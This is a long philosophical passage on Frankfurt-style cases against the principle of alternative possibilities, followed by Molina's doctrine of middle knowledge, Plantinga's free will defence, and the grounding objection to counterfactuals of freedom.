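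- **The sign guarantees the decision.** An earlier event then determines what Jones decides. Libertarians deny that anyone is responsible for such a decision, so it begs the question against them to assume that Jones is.
- **The sign does not guarantee the decision.** Jones can then show the sign and still decide to vote for Carter. The computer would not stop him, because it has already detected the sign that keeps it inactive. So Jones has a real alternative.

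Compatibilists can accept the first possibility, since they think people can be responsible for determined decisions. And if an incompatibilist thinks that determinism rules out responsibility only because she accepts the principle of alternative possibilities, she cannot use that view to defend the principle. But the dilemma does answer the claim that libertarians can accept Frankfurt's example as it stands.

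One reply is to accept that the sign determines Jones's decision and leave open whether he is responsible. If he is not, the computer cannot be the reason, because it did nothing. But if the sign already determines his decision, he would have no alternative even without the computer. We can therefore learn little about whether alternatives matter from the computer's irrelevance to his responsibility.

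Fischer (1995), in *Libertarianism And Avoidability*, uses a model of choice that Daniel Dennett had suggested for libertarians. On this model, chance affects which considerations occur to Jones as he deliberates, but once he judges that voting for Reagan is best, that judgment determines his decision. Black can use the judgment as the sign. Jones's decision then has an undetermined history, even though the sign guarantees it. (Fischer also notes that Black might not need a sign that guarantees the decision if some form of Molinism is true.)

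Jones could still have reached a different judgment. Fischer answers with an example in which a baby falls into a swimming pool in front of you, and you could easily pick it up. He finds it implausible that you deserve praise for saving the baby only because you could have judged it best to let it drown. This seems right, but you had no good reason to let the baby drown, whereas Jones may have had good reasons to vote for Carter. The possibility that those reasons would have persuaded him seems more relevant to his responsibility.

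### Cases designed to avoid the dilemma

Mele and Robb (1998), in *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases*, dispense with the sign. Their example involves two processes in the brain of a man called Bob:

1. Black starts a process in Bob's brain that will make him decide to steal a car at a certain time, unless he makes that decision on his own at exactly that time. Bob is not aware of it.
2. Bob meanwhile deliberates about whether to steal the car. Nothing determines how his deliberation will turn out, and Black's process does not affect it.
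3. If Bob's deliberation leads him to decide to steal the car at that time, it causes the decision and Black's process does not.
4. If his deliberation does not lead to that decision, Black's process causes it instead and prevents any contrary decision.

In fact, Bob decides to steal the car through his own deliberation. Black never has to predict what Bob will do, so there is no sign for the dilemma to apply to.

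Critics ask why Black's process, which is deterministic and still running when Bob decides, does not also cause the decision. Mele and Robb reply that Bob's brain is built so that his own deliberation takes precedence. Widerker and Carlos Moya doubt that this is possible, because it is unclear what would stop Black's process from having its effect.

In David Hunt's example, Jones deliberates in the normal way, with no second process at work, but something has blocked every neural pathway that could have led to a different decision. His thoughts happen to follow the only open path, so they never reach a blockage. The idea goes back to John Locke's example of a man who gladly stays in a room without knowing that someone has locked the door. Unlike Jones, Locke's man could have decided differently, even though he could not have left.

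Jones's decision may no longer be undetermined. Derk Pereboom compares an atom that could swerve at random as it falls with an atom falling inside a tube that fits it exactly. The second atom cannot swerve, so its path may not be undetermined. Mele and Robb's example raises a similar worry, because Black's process neutralises the parts of the brain that Bob would need to decide otherwise. Moya adds that Bob would have decided to steal the car even if he had learned that its anti-theft device would almost certainly kill him. If his deliberation could not have responded to such a strong reason, it is less obvious that he is responsible for the result.

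Pereboom's own example avoids these problems by making a different decision depend on an earlier thought. Joe is considering whether to claim an illegal tax deduction. He can decide against it only if a moral reason first occurs to him with a certain force. Even then, he might decide to claim it. Without his knowledge, a neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make him claim the deduction if it detects such a reason. No moral reason occurs to him with enough force, and he decides on his own to evade tax.

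The device is set off if a strong moral reason occurs to Joe, which he would need before he could decide to pay his tax, rather than by a sign that he will evade it. Such a reason might occur to him at any moment before he decides, so its absence up to a given time does not determine his decision. The libertarian therefore has no obvious ground for denying that Joe is responsible. But Joe could not have decided to pay, because the reason he would have needed first would have set off the device.

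Joe might still have had an alternative, which was to think harder about the moral reasons. Ginet also objects that Joe is perhaps responsible only for deciding at the exact moment he did, and that he could have avoided this. If a moral reason had struck him just before, he might not have decided on his own, at that moment, to evade tax.

Defenders of Pereboom's example answer that such alternatives are not robust, meaning that they could not explain why Joe is to blame. Michael McKenna suggests that a relevant alternative must be within the person's control, less bad than what he did, and reasonable for him to consider from his own point of view. Joe had no reason to think that merely paying attention to morality would keep him from deciding to evade tax. Pereboom later revised both his test of robustness and the example in reply to Moya, Widerker and others.

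Lockie argues that the revised example also fails, because Joe either has relevant alternatives or is not to blame. *Frankfurtian Reflections* replies that the alternatives are probably not robust enough, and that the arguments against blaming him may beg the question.

Pereboom's example is more convincing if Joe could not have brought a moral reason to mind by trying. If it was up to him to think harder about the moral reasons, we might blame him for failing to do so, and he could have avoided that failure. But if it was just chance whether a moral reason occurred to him, it is hard to see how this gave him an alternative that matters.

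Widerker, who helped develop the dilemma, has since rejected the principle while remaining a libertarian. In *A defense of Frankfurt-friendly libertarianism*, he considers why determinism should excuse anyone if having no alternative is not in itself an excuse.

### Does Black take away any ability?

Vihvelin, Smith and Fara, who explain abilities as dispositions, reply that Black masks Jones's ability to vote for Carter without removing it. His device only monitors Jones's brain, so Jones keeps all his general abilities. If responsibility requires only a general ability to do otherwise, Jones meets that requirement.

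But this makes the principle much weaker than most of its defenders intended. We would not blame a tied-up lifeguard for failing to save someone, although she would still have the general ability to swim. Jones likewise seems to lack the specific ability to vote for Carter.

Vihvelin also questions whether Jones lacks even that ability. Alvarez (2009), in *Actions, thought-experiments and the 'Principle of alternate possibilities'*, illustrates part of the problem with the example of a man who goes to London by train and would have gone by coach if he had not taken the train. It does not follow that he could not have stayed at home. Similarly, we cannot infer that Jones's act was unavoidable just because Black would have made him perform it. Alvarez thinks the inference requires at least that Black's intervention would have been irresistible. Vihvelin argues that even this would not be enough,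 because Black did not actually intervene.

Alvarez objects that Black could not make Jones perform an unavoidable act. If an earthquake moved Jim's limbs exactly as they move when he dances the samba, he would not be dancing. Similarly, Black could not make Jones act just by making his body move. Frankfurt answers that Black could make Jones decide to act. But Alvarez doubts that an event Black produced in Jones's brain would count as a decision, since it would not come from Jones's reasoning or from his response to his situation.

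Black could influence a real decision by threatening Jones, but threats work by making the alternatives very unattractive, and Jones could still refuse. Alvarez says the same about compulsive behaviour, such as repeated washing. She thinks the person can avoid it on any particular occasion, and that the compulsion lies in the overall pattern.

If Alvarez is right, Black would at most have produced movements like those of voting for Reagan, and would not have made Jones vote. Fischer has therefore suggested an example in which Black would kill the agent if the agent were about to decide differently, so the agent could not have performed any other act. Alvarez replies that the principle requires only that the agent could have refrained from the act he performed. By the same reasoning, she thinks Hunt's Jones may have an alternative, because his deliberation might simply have stopped.

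If every act must be avoidable, as this defence holds, and determinism would make everything unavoidable, then nobody would act in a deterministic world. Most compatibilists and many incompatibilists would find that hard to believe. The two sides normally take for granted that people in such a world would act, and argue about whether they would act freely.

### Responding to reasons

If Frankfurt is right, compatibilists can stop arguing about whether the official was able to refuse, but they still need to explain what made her responsible. Frankfurt later answered that a responsible person identifies with the motives that lead her to act. For example, a drug addict who is glad to be addicted may be responsible for taking the drug even if he cannot resist it.

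Fischer and Ravizza base their answer on a distinction between regulative control, which requires alternatives, and guidance control, which does not. In their example, Sally steers a driving-school car to the right. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have turned the car right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally has guidance control because she is the one steering the car, but she lacks regulative control over its direction.

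For Fischer and Ravizza, guidance control depends on whether the mechanism that actually produces the act, such as ordinary deliberation, responds to reasons. In a simple version of the test, we keep this mechanism the same and ask whether there is a possible situation in which the person has a sufficient reason to do otherwise, recognises it and acts on it. Jones passes if his ordinary deliberation would have led him to vote for Carter in some situation where he had sufficient reason to. Black's intervention does not count, because it would replace Jones's deliberation with a different mechanism.

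The test still uses counterfactuals, but they describe the process that actually took place. They do not imply that Jones could have brought about the situation in which he votes for Carter. So the official's deliberation may respond to reasons even if it was determined that she would take the money and she could not have refused it in her actual situation.

One difficulty is saying which changes leave the mechanism the same. Moya's objection to Mele and Robb shows why this matters. The mechanism that leads Bob to steal the car does not respond to reasons if it includes Black's blockages, but Bob may pass the test if it does not include them. The simple version of the test is also very undemanding, because it requires only one situation in which the person responds to a reason, not the pattern of situations that Schlosser requires.

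### Being the source of one's acts

Some incompatibilists accept Frankfurt's conclusion about alternatives but think that determinism would still rule out responsibility, because nobody would be the ultimate source of their actions. Pereboom defends this view, called source incompatibilism, with examples in which scientists manipulate a man called Professor Plum. Black does not stop Jones from being the source of his action, because Black contributes nothing to it.

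Van Inwagen's Direct Argument reaches a similar conclusion without using the principle of alternative possibilities. It resembles the Consequence Argument but concerns responsibility instead of choice. Its crucial premise is that if a person is not responsible for something, she is not responsible for its inevitable consequences either.

Frankfurt's example seems to be a problem for that premise. Black's readiness to intervene makes it inevitable that Jones will vote for Reagan. Jones is not responsible for that readiness, yet he seems to be responsible for his vote. An incompatibilist could restrict the premise to conditions that actually bring about the act, which would exclude Black's readiness but include deterministic causes. A compatibilist would probably reject the restricted premise, because she thinks causes can bring about an act through a person's own reasoning without making that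 person less responsible for it.

Some source incompatibilists keep the principle. Kane holds that people are the ultimate sources of what they do only if they formed their own characters through earlier choices that they could have made differently. On his view, a person can be responsible for an act she cannot avoid, but only because she had alternatives earlier.

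## Molina's view of what free agents would do

Frankfurt's Black has to find out in advance what Jones will decide, which is difficult if nothing determines the decision. Black wouldn't need a sign of the decision if he knew what Jones would freely do in that situation. Luis de Molina (1535–1600), a Spanish Jesuit, held that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation.

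Molina wanted to explain how God can plan a world in detail if people are free. According to Freddoso (2013), in *Introduction to the Problem of Free Will and Divine Causality*, Molina shared with his Dominican opponents a doctrine of providence on which God plans the entire history of the world and either specifically intends or specifically permits everything that happens. But Molina was also a libertarian. He thought that a person acts freely only if, given everything required for acting, she is able either to act or not to act. According to *Göttlicher Plan und menschliche Freiheit*, a German edition of the key chapter of Molina's main work, the Council of Trent had held that people accept God's grace freely and are able to reject it.

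If the official is free in this sense, God cannot cause her to take the money freely. He can arrange for her to work in the permit office, but her situation leaves both choices open. To decide whether to create her and put her there, he needs to know what she would do if he did. Knowing only what will actually happen would not help, because that would include her choice only if he had already decided to create her and put her there.

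### The order of God's knowledge

Theologians before Molina usually divided God's knowledge into two kinds. In his *Concordia* of 1588, Molina added a third between them, which gives the following order:

1. **Natural knowledge:** God knows everything that must be the case and everything that could be. For example, he knows that the official could take the money in a certain situation and that she could refuse it.
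2. **Middle knowledge:** God knows what every possible free creature would freely do in every situation, including creatures he never creates.
3. **The decision to create:** God chooses which creatures to create and what to do for them.
4. **Free knowledge:** God knows what will happen, because he knows both his own decision and how free creatures would respond.

This is an order of explanation, and Molina did not think that God learns anything over time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* compares this order to arithmetic. God's knowledge that one plus one equals two depends on his grasp of the numbers, but he never grasped the numbers without knowing the sum.

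Suppose God knows that the official would freely take the money in situation C. If he decides to bring C about, he can infer that she will take it, although he does not cause her to. Garcia (2018), in *Leibniz, a Friend of Molinism*, points out that such a situation can itself include other people's free choices. C includes the contractor's free decision to offer the money, which God cannot simply bring about either. He has to rely on a counterfactual about the contractor, whose situation also includes other people's free choices, and so on. The planning is extremely complex, but not difficult for an infinite mind.

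It is less clear how God could know these counterfactuals. Molina said that God's intellect so far surpasses created wills that he "supercomprehends" them, meaning that he understands more about them than is needed to comprehend them fully. Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit defender of middle knowledge, objected that comprehending something already means understanding everything about it. Mooney (2020) says in *How God Knows Counterfactuals of Freedom* that he knows of no philosopher today who accepts Molina's explanation. He suggests instead that God is directly aware that certain counterfactuals are true, rather as we are directly aware of our own thoughts. This explanation assumes that some counterfactuals of freedom are true.

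### Two marks of a counterfactual of freedom

Garcia thinks Molina's doctrine consists mainly of two claims about counterfactuals of freedom. The first is that they are contingent, meaning that any true one could have been false. If the official necessarily took the money in C, she could not refuse it there.

The second is that they are prevolitional. Cohen, in *Counterfactuals of Divine Freedom*, defines a truth as prevolitional for someone if and only if no act of that person's will makes it true, even in part. Molina thought that if God decided what the official would do in C, God would have too much control over her choice for it to be free.

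| Kind of knowledge | Example | Could it have been false? | Does it depend on God's will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | She could refuse the money in C | No | No |
| Middle | If she were in C, she would freely take the money | Yes | No |
| Free | She takes the money | Yes | Yes |

C has to be a complete situation. Mooney quotes the Molinist Thomas Flint, who includes in C everything any agent has done beforehand and everything other agents are doing at the same time. But Cohen notes that C cannot include the truth of the counterfactual itself, because then C would entail that the official takes the money, and she could not refuse it in C.

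### David at Keilah

The Jesuits often cited a story from 1 Samuel 23. After rescuing the town of Keilah from the Philistines, David hears that King Saul plans to besiege it and capture him. He consults God through an ephod, apparently an instrument of divination that gave yes-or-no answers. He asks whether Saul will come and whether the townspeople will hand him over, and the answer to both questions is yes. So David leaves with his men, and neither event happens.

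Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, sets out the two conditionals that the Jesuits thought God knew:

1. If David remained in Keilah, Saul would lay siege to it.
2. If David remained there and Saul laid siege to the town, its people would hand David over.

God's answers cannot have been simple predictions, because as predictions they would have been false. The Jesuits also assumed that Saul and the townspeople would have acted freely, so David's presence would not have compelled them. To know what would happen to David if he stayed, God must know both conditionals, since the second applies only if Saul freely chooses to come.

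The story does not show that God has middle knowledge. Adams points out that David would have been prudent to leave even if God had told him only what Saul and the townspeople would *probably* do. Saul's intentions and the townspeople's character could make such a probable claim true, but middle knowledge has to cover what they definitely would have done. Freddoso reports that the Dominicans cited the same biblical passages. They agreed with Molina that God knows what people would do in situations that never arise, but disagreed with him about how God knows it.

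### Curley Smith and the smaller bribe

A more recent example comes from Alvin Plantinga, who revived the idea of middle knowledge in the 1970s. Curley Smith, a fictional mayor of Boston, has accepted a bribe of $35,000, and it seems obvious that he would also have accepted $36,000. Adams, who doubts that anyone could have middle knowledge, agrees that Smith would have taken the larger bribe. But he thinks this is true partly because Smith did take the smaller one, and an extra thousand dollars would not have made him less likely to accept. If so, what Smith would have done was not settled before God decided to create him, and God could not have used it in making that decision.

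It is harder to say whether Smith would have accepted $20,000. He might have thought the sum too small to be worth the risk. In *Tooley and Evil* (1981), Plantinga restates his assumption that one of the following is true:

- If Smith had been offered $20,000 and had been free to accept or reject it, he would have accepted it.
- If Smith had been offered $20,000 and had been free to accept or reject it, he would not have accepted it.

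On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, "Smith would accept" and "Smith would reject" are both false if Smith accepts in some of the closest worlds and rejects in others. *A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense* explains that the standard Molinist assumes one member of such a pair is true when it concerns a free choice in a sufficiently specific situation. Molinists do not have to assume this for every subject. They disagree about what could make one member of the pair true.

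### Worlds that God could not create

Plantinga uses the example to argue that even an omnipotent God could not create just any possible world. He distinguishes strongly actualising something, which means causing it, from weakly actualising it, which means causing circumstances in which it would happen. So God might weakly actualise Smith's free acceptance of a bribe by causing him to receive the offer and leaving him free.

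The argument, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

1. Let W be a possible world where Smith freely accepts $20,000, and let T be everything that God causes in W.
2. Smith's acceptance is free, so T does not entail it. There is therefore another possible world, W*, in which God causes exactly the same things and Smith rejects the money.
3. Suppose that if God had caused T, Smith would have accepted. God could not then have made W* actual, because he would have had to cause T, and Smith would have accepted.
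4. Suppose instead that if God had caused T, Smith would have rejected the money. By the same reasoning, God could not have made W actual.
5. So there is at least one possible world that God could not have made actual.

Michael Tooley objected that God might have brought about T indirectly, in which case Smith might have chosen differently. Plantinga replied that God causes T directly in W*, so a world in which he brings it about indirectly is not W*. This seems right. Tooley also objected to the assumption that one of the two conditionals about Smith is true. But Plantinga had already given a second version of the argument that doesn't need this assumption, and Adams thinks this version succeeds.

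Molinists call a world feasible if every counterfactual of freedom that is actually true is also true in that world. God can create only feasible worlds. God does not choose which worlds are feasible, although this is contingent.

### The free will defence

J. L. Mackie argued in 1955 that evil and an omnipotent, wholly good God cannot both exist. Someone might respond that God had to allow evil to create free people. One can reply that in some possible worlds everyone is free and always does what is right, and ask why God did not create one of those.

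Plantinga answers that perhaps no world with moral good but no moral evil is feasible. Roughly, a possible person suffers from transworld depravity if she would do at least one wrong thing if God created her and left her free, no matter what else he did. If this is true of every possible free person, God cannot create such a world. Plantinga claims only that this is possible, because showing that two propositions are consistent requires only a possible situation in which both are true.

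Otte writes in *Transworld Depravity and Unobtainable Worlds* that many philosophers think this defence shows conclusively that God and evil are logically compatible. Alexander Pruss disagrees. According to Speak's reply to him, *Domination and the Free Will Defense*, Pruss argues that God is necessarily able to actualise a world with at least one free creature who never does wrong. If so, it is not possible that everyone suffers from transworld depravity.

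Adams accepts that God and evil are logically compatible, but he thinks Molina and Suárez would have denied that anyone suffers from transworld depravity. They believed that God has endless ways of influencing people's thoughts and feelings without determining their choices. Molina held that God kept Jesus and Mary from all sin by giving them help to which he knew they would freely respond. God could presumably have done the same for others. So even if Plantinga's defence shows that God and evil are compatible, Molina's theory makes it harder to explain why God allows so much wrongdoing.

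The defence also depends on incompatibilism. If people can be free when something determines their choices, God could have caused everyone to choose rightly and still left them free.

### Why "she would accept" does not rule out "she could refuse"

Suppose it is true that if the official were in C, she would freely take the money, and suppose God brings C about. Molinists hold that it follows that she will not refuse, but not that she cannot. They argue that neither C nor God's will makes her take the money, so she has the power to refuse in exactly that situation but does not use it.

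Cohen illustrates this power with the example of Roy, who freely orders pizza in a restaurant but could have ordered spaghetti. "The restaurant" again stands for a complete situation. It is true that if Roy were in the restaurant, he would freely order pizza. But if he had ordered spaghetti there, that counterfactual would have been false, and it would have been true that he would freely order spaghetti. Since Roy was able to order spaghetti, he was able to do something such that, if he had done it, a different counterfactual would have been true. Molinists call this counterfactual power.

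Similarly, if the official were going to refuse the money in C, it would never have been true that she would take it there. God would have known that she would refuse, and might have planned differently. She doesn't need the power to make a true counterfactual become false to be able to refuse, just as nobody needs to change what was true on Monday to act differently on Friday.

Counterfactual power over counterfactuals of freedom resembles the ability Lewis claimed when he said he was able to do something such that, if he had done it, a law would have been broken. But Lewis was defending an ability to act contrary to what the past and the laws determine. Molinists deny that these determine free choices, so they can accept the counterfactual power and still reject Lewis's compatibilism.

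Having counterfactual power over a truth is also weaker than being its source. The Internet Encyclopedia suggests that a counterfactual of freedom depends on the will of the person it is about. Cohen argues that Molinists cannot accept this. Some counterfactuals concern situations that never arise, so no actual choice can help make them true. And God must be able to use all of them before he creates anyone. Cohen concludes that a Molinist should deny that any counterfactual about Roy is true even partly because of what Roy chooses. Critics doubt that this leaves people enough control over what they do.

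### The Thomist alternative

Molina's chief opponent was Domingo Báñez, a Dominican who followed Thomas Aquinas. Báñez agreed that God knows what people would freely do, but held that such truths depend on God's will. He thought God moves people's wills to particular acts through "premotions", which always have their intended effect. On this view, God knows what the official would do in any situation because he knows how he would move her. Báñez counted this as part of God's free knowledge, so he saw no need for middle knowledge.

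Freddoso stresses that both sides were libertarians about created causes. Neither Báñez nor Molina thought that the official's upbringing, her desires or the size of the bribe determined her choice. They disagreed about God's part in the choice. In the Jesuit view, God acts together with her will rather than on it. Freddoso compares this to two men lifting a refrigerator that neither could lift alone. Dominicans thought this view made her too independent of God, because she would be the first source of any goodness in her own choices.

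Thomists also say that the official could have refused. Necessarily, if God moves her to take the money, she takes it. But she keeps her natural power to refuse, and would have used it if God had moved her to. This resembles the conditional analysis of ability, with God's action in place of her choice, and it faces a similar objection, that she has no control over how God moves her. Thomists answer that God is not just another cause competing with her will, and that he can determine both what she does and that she does it freely. Molina found this impossible to understand, and Báñez replied that it was impious to measure God's power by what people can conceive.

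The two views also differ on which worlds God can create. If God's will settles what Smith would do, God could have made either W or W* actual, so Plantinga's defence is not available. Thomists say that any defect in a wrong act comes from the creature and not from God. Jesuits agree, but can add that God did not decide what the creature would do.

In 1597, Pope Clement VIII set up a commission to examine the dispute. The commission ended ten years later, when Paul V forbade each side to call the other's position heretical. He promised a decision at a suitable time, but no pope has yet given one.

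Leibniz later took a position between the two. Garcia argues that Leibniz accepted a version of both marks, but not Molina's view that a free choice is causally undetermined. Leibniz held that a person's reasons fully explain her choice, though they "incline" her towards it without making it necessary. On this view, God knows what she would choose because he knows how the options would appear to her. If this is coherent, someone can hold that counterfactuals of freedom are contingent and independent of God's will without being a libertarian.

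## What could make a counterfactual of freedom true

Molina's theory requires that, before God decided to create anyone, it was true that the official would freely take the money in situation C. Critics ask what could have made this true. Adams gave this challenge its modern form, and philosophers call it the grounding objection.

### Adams's argument

Suppose that the contractor never makes his offer, so C never arises. Adams's reasoning about David and Saul then applies to the claim that if the official were in C, she would freely take the money:

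1. If this claim is true, something makes it true.
2. Her taking the money does not make it true, because she never takes it.
3. C does not make it true by necessitating her choice, either logically or through the laws of nature, because the choice would be free.
4. Her character, desires and intentions do not make it true, because a free person can act out of character, change her mind or fail to do what she intended.
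5. God's will does not make it true, because Molinists say that God knows it before he decides anything.
6. Nothing else could make it true.
7. So the claim is not true.

The same reasoning applies to the claim that she would refuse, so Adams thinks neither claim is true. But he accepts that she would probably take the money, because her character and intentions are enough to make that true.

Suárez would have rejected step 6. He thought that for each situation and act, every possible person has either the property of being someone who would freely do the act or the property of being someone who would freely refrain. On his view, nothing else about the person, and nothing outside her, explains which property she has. Adams replies that he has no idea what such a property would be, though he admits that it is very hard to refute someone who claims to understand it. Otte (1987), in *A defense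 of middle knowledge*, held that Adams had not shown that counterfactuals of freedom are necessarily false, but conceded that he himself had not shown that they could be true.

Plantinga, like Lewis, explained the truth of these conditionals by how similar possible worlds are to the actual one. Adams thinks this only restates the problem, because we still have to say which similarities count. If David had stayed in Keilah and Saul had left him alone, the later history of Israel might have gone much as it actually did, but that is no reason to think Saul would have left him alone. Similarity of character seems relevant. But if it always decided the matter, it would never be true that someone might have acted out of character, and most of us believe that people often might have.

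Adams also argues that the possible-worlds account makes these conditionals true too late for God to use them when deciding what to create. The account relies on which worlds are most like the actual one, and that depends partly on what God creates. Suppose God created Adam and Eve because he knew that if he did, there would be more moral good than moral evil. He could instead have made no free creatures. Adams does not see how a world without free creatures could be more like a world where most free choices are good than like one where most are bad. If it could not, the conditional about Adam and Eve is true only because God decided to make some free creatures, so he cannot have based that decision on it.

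If C does arise, step 2 no longer holds. Merricks (2011), in *Truth and Molinism*, imagines that someone offered Smith a bribe at a certain time in Chicago and he took it. If we are then asked what Smith would have done if someone had offered him a bribe at that time, the right answer seems to be that he would have taken it, because he did. Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories give the same answer. But this does not help Molinists much, because a truth that depends on Smith's act comes too late to guide God.

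### Facts about what someone would do

One of Plantinga's two replies in 1985 was that he found it much clearer that some counterfactuals of freedom could be true than that all truths need grounds of this kind. It is reasonable to reject a general principle if it conflicts with something more certain. But Davison (2004), in *Craig on the Grounding Objection to Middle Knowledge*, objects that Plantinga's example of Curley Smith's larger bribe does not help, because before creation Smith had not taken the smaller bribe.

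Plantinga's other reply was that if truths do need grounds, counterfactuals of freedom can have them. If I freely did something yesterday, what makes it true that I did it may simply be that I did it. Similarly, what makes it true that Smith would have taken a certain bribe may simply be that he is such that he would have taken it.

Guleserian (2008), in *Ontological Determination and the Grounding Objection to Counterfactuals of Freedom*, takes this suggestion seriously and argues that it would make people unfree. Before creation, there is no official to be such that she would take the money. The fact must therefore be about something that exists whether or not she does. In Plantinga's metaphysics, this could be her essence, a property that she has and nobody else could have. Her essence would be such that if someone had it and was in C, that person would take the money. Guleserian then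 reasons as follows:

1. The fact about her essence, together with her existence, determines that she is such that she would take the money in C.
2. That fact about her, together with C's arising, determines that she takes it.
3. So facts about her essence and her situation determine her act, and she does not take the money freely.

He uses "determines" to mean that one fact holds because of another, as an object has mass because its parts do. This is different from causing, and it requires more than entailment. He therefore does not think that God's foreknowledge would threaten freedom. God's belief that Socrates will refuse to escape from prison entails that Socrates will refuse, but God has the belief because of what Socrates does. The fact about the official's essence cannot depend on her act in this way, because it holds even if she never exists.

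A Molinist could try reversing the dependence, so that the agent's act explains the fact about her essence. But then there is no such fact if C never arises. If C does arise, God could have prevented the fact by not creating her, so it was not available to guide him.

A Molinist can also accept that the fact about her essence and her situation together entail the act, but deny that they determine it. The fact is only about what she would freely do, and does not make her do it. Guleserian thinks a Molinist who says this overlooks an obvious dependence. He supports his judgment with examples but suggests that we may have to treat determination as a basic notion, so a Molinist who does not share the judgment has not been refuted. Still, he has found a real difference between the cases that Plantinga compared. When I have acted, my act is an event with its own causes and effects, and it would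 have happened even if nobody had stated any propositions about it. When an offer is never made, we can say nothing about the supposed fact except to repeat the conditional.

Baldwin (2013), in *Putting Uninstantiated Human Person Essences to Work*, also proposes to answer the objection with the essences of people who do not exist, developing an idea of Edward Wierenga's. This gives the conditionals a subject before creation. But we can still ask why the official's essence has the property of taking the money in C rather than the property of refusing it. Guleserian's argument about freedom also applies.

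Sijuwade (2022), in *Middle Knowledge and the Grounding Objection*, looks for grounds in other possible worlds. He adopts a form of Lewis's modal realism, the view that other possible worlds are as real as ours. Someone in another world could then really perform an act that nobody performs here, and such acts could make counterfactuals of freedom true independently of God's will. But if the official's choice is free, there are worlds where someone just like her takes the money in C and worlds where someone just like her refuses it. A modal realist still has to answer Adams's question about which worlds are closest, and explain why the ones where she takes it are the ones that count.

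### Whether every truth needs a truth-maker

The first step of Adams's argument looks like an instance of a general theory, held by some philosophers, that every truth has a truth-maker. A truth-maker is something whose existence guarantees that a proposition is true. Craig (2001), in *Middle Knowledge, Truth-Makers, and the "Grounding Objection"*, complains that critics of Molinism have assumed such a theory without stating or defending it.

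Craig gives several examples of truths that no concrete object seems to make true. Dinosaurs are extinct, but no dinosaur makes this true. If all ravens are black, this truth covers more than the ravens that happen to exist. There is no aether, the invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed in, yet it is true that a rigid rod moving through it would have contracted. He adds that truth-maker theory is a minority view with problems of its own. Greg Restall showed that, on the theory's usual axioms, every truth-maker makes every truth true, so that snow's being white would make it true that grass is green.

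Craig proposes that if counterfactuals of freedom need truth-makers, their truth-makers are what he calls counterfacts. For example, the fact that Craig would buy a Mercedes if he were rich makes the statement "If Craig were rich, he would buy a Mercedes" true. Since God did not decide these facts, they hold before he creates anything.

In *The grounding objection to middle knowledge revisited*, Cowan argues that the Molinist replies are inadequate. Davison is inclined to accept Molinism, but he thinks Craig's reply is incomplete. According to Davison, the critics need only the principle that a truth about a specific person must have an explanation in that person's actual situation, not the stronger claim that every truth needs a ground. Truths about dinosaurs and the aether are not counterexamples to that principle. Davison also thinks counterfacts explain very little, because we can ask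 why a counterfact holds just as we can ask why the conditional is true. He concludes that Molinists should probably say that nothing explains these truths, and that the theory may be worth accepting anyway.

Craig (2006) answers in *Ducking Friendly Fire* that Davison's principle has exceptions too. It is true that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo, even though he no longer exists and so has no actual situation. Craig also suspects that Davison is asking for something libertarians cannot accept. If Jones is freely writing a letter to his wife, nothing fully explains why he does that rather than something else. So libertarians already believe in unexplained facts about free choices, and counterfacts are further facts of this kind.

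This seems to confuse what explains an act with what makes it true that the act occurs. A libertarian may be unable to explain why Jones is writing the letter, but she can point to the act that makes it true that he is writing it. Critics of Molinism are asking what makes the claim about the official true, and when C never arises there is no act to point to. One can believe that free acts have no full explanation without believing that there are also unexplained facts about acts that nobody performs.

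Craig also argues that we should judge Molinism as a whole, without requiring proof of each assumption. He compares it to relativity, in which Einstein postulated that the one-way speed of light is constant. Physicists accept this postulate although they can measure only light's round-trip speed. But they accept relativity largely because its predictions succeed, whereas Molinism's main attraction is that it reconciles detailed providence with libertarian freedom. That may be a reason to hope that Molinism is true, but it does not explain what the truth of counterfactuals of freedom would consist in.

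Merricks does without truth-makers more carefully. He accepts that truth depends on the world. It is true that there are no white ravens because there are no white ravens. But no entity, such as the absence of white ravens, needs to exist to guarantee this. Similarly, he says, it is true that the official would take the money in C because, if she were in C, she would take it. Lewis wrote that if there are true counterfactuals of freedom about situations that never arise, they "just are true". Merricks disagrees, because he thinks they too depend on how the world is.

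Merricks argues that ordinary counterfactuals lack truth-makers too. The claim that a fragile glass would shatter if someone struck it implies that the glass isn't protected by a fink, such as Lewis's sorcerer, who is ready to make the glass unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. But neither the glass's fragility nor its molecular structure guarantees that there is no such sorcerer. Merricks concludes that no such feature of the glass is a truth-maker for the claim, and that demanding truth-makers only for claims about free choices would be a double standard.

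The example shows that the demand for truth-makers is too strong, but the critics can state their objection without that demand. If the laws of nature are deterministic, it follows from those laws, the structure of the glass, and the absence of sorcerers or anything else that would interfere that the glass would shatter. But even a full description of everything that ever exists or happens, together with all the laws and everyone's character, would not entail that the official would take the money in C. Two worlds could therefore be alike in all these respects and differ only in what she would have done in a situation that arises in neither of them. Molinists have to accept this. Merricks can say that the worlds also differ in what he calls their "subjunctive aspect", but by this he means only that different counterfactuals hold in them.

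### Truths about the past and the future

Molinists often reply that truths about the past and the future have the same problem. If presentism is right and only present things exist, the Battle of Waterloo doesn't exist to make it true that Napoleon lost, and tomorrow's choice doesn't exist to make it true today that the official will refuse. Yet most people think there are truths about both the past and the future.

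Freddoso developed the comparison in 1988. He suggested that a claim about the future has adequate grounds now if the corresponding present-tense claim *will* have them when the time comes. "The official will refuse tomorrow" is grounded today if "the official is refusing" will be grounded tomorrow. In the same way, he thought, a counterfactual of freedom has grounds if the claim about the person's act *would* have them in the situation described.

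Timothy O'Connor objected that this starts an endless regress, because "will have grounds" is another claim about the future that needs grounds of its own. Craig replied that the regress is harmless. In his view, the fact that the original claim's present-tense counterpart will have a ground makes the original claim true, and facts do not need truth-makers. Each further claim about the future follows from the one before. O'Connor preferred to say that claims about the future can be true without having grounds now, and he reluctantly admitted that Molinists could coherently say something similar about counterfactuals.

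But if the official refuses tomorrow, her refusal will make today's prediction of it true, and if she refused yesterday, that refusal makes it true that she did. When C never arises, there is no taking or refusing at any time, so no such event can make the counterfactual true. Adams had noticed this about David and Saul. Suárez thought that a prediction could be true by corresponding to the event it predicts, but Saul never besieged Keilah, so there was no siege for the counterfactual to correspond to.

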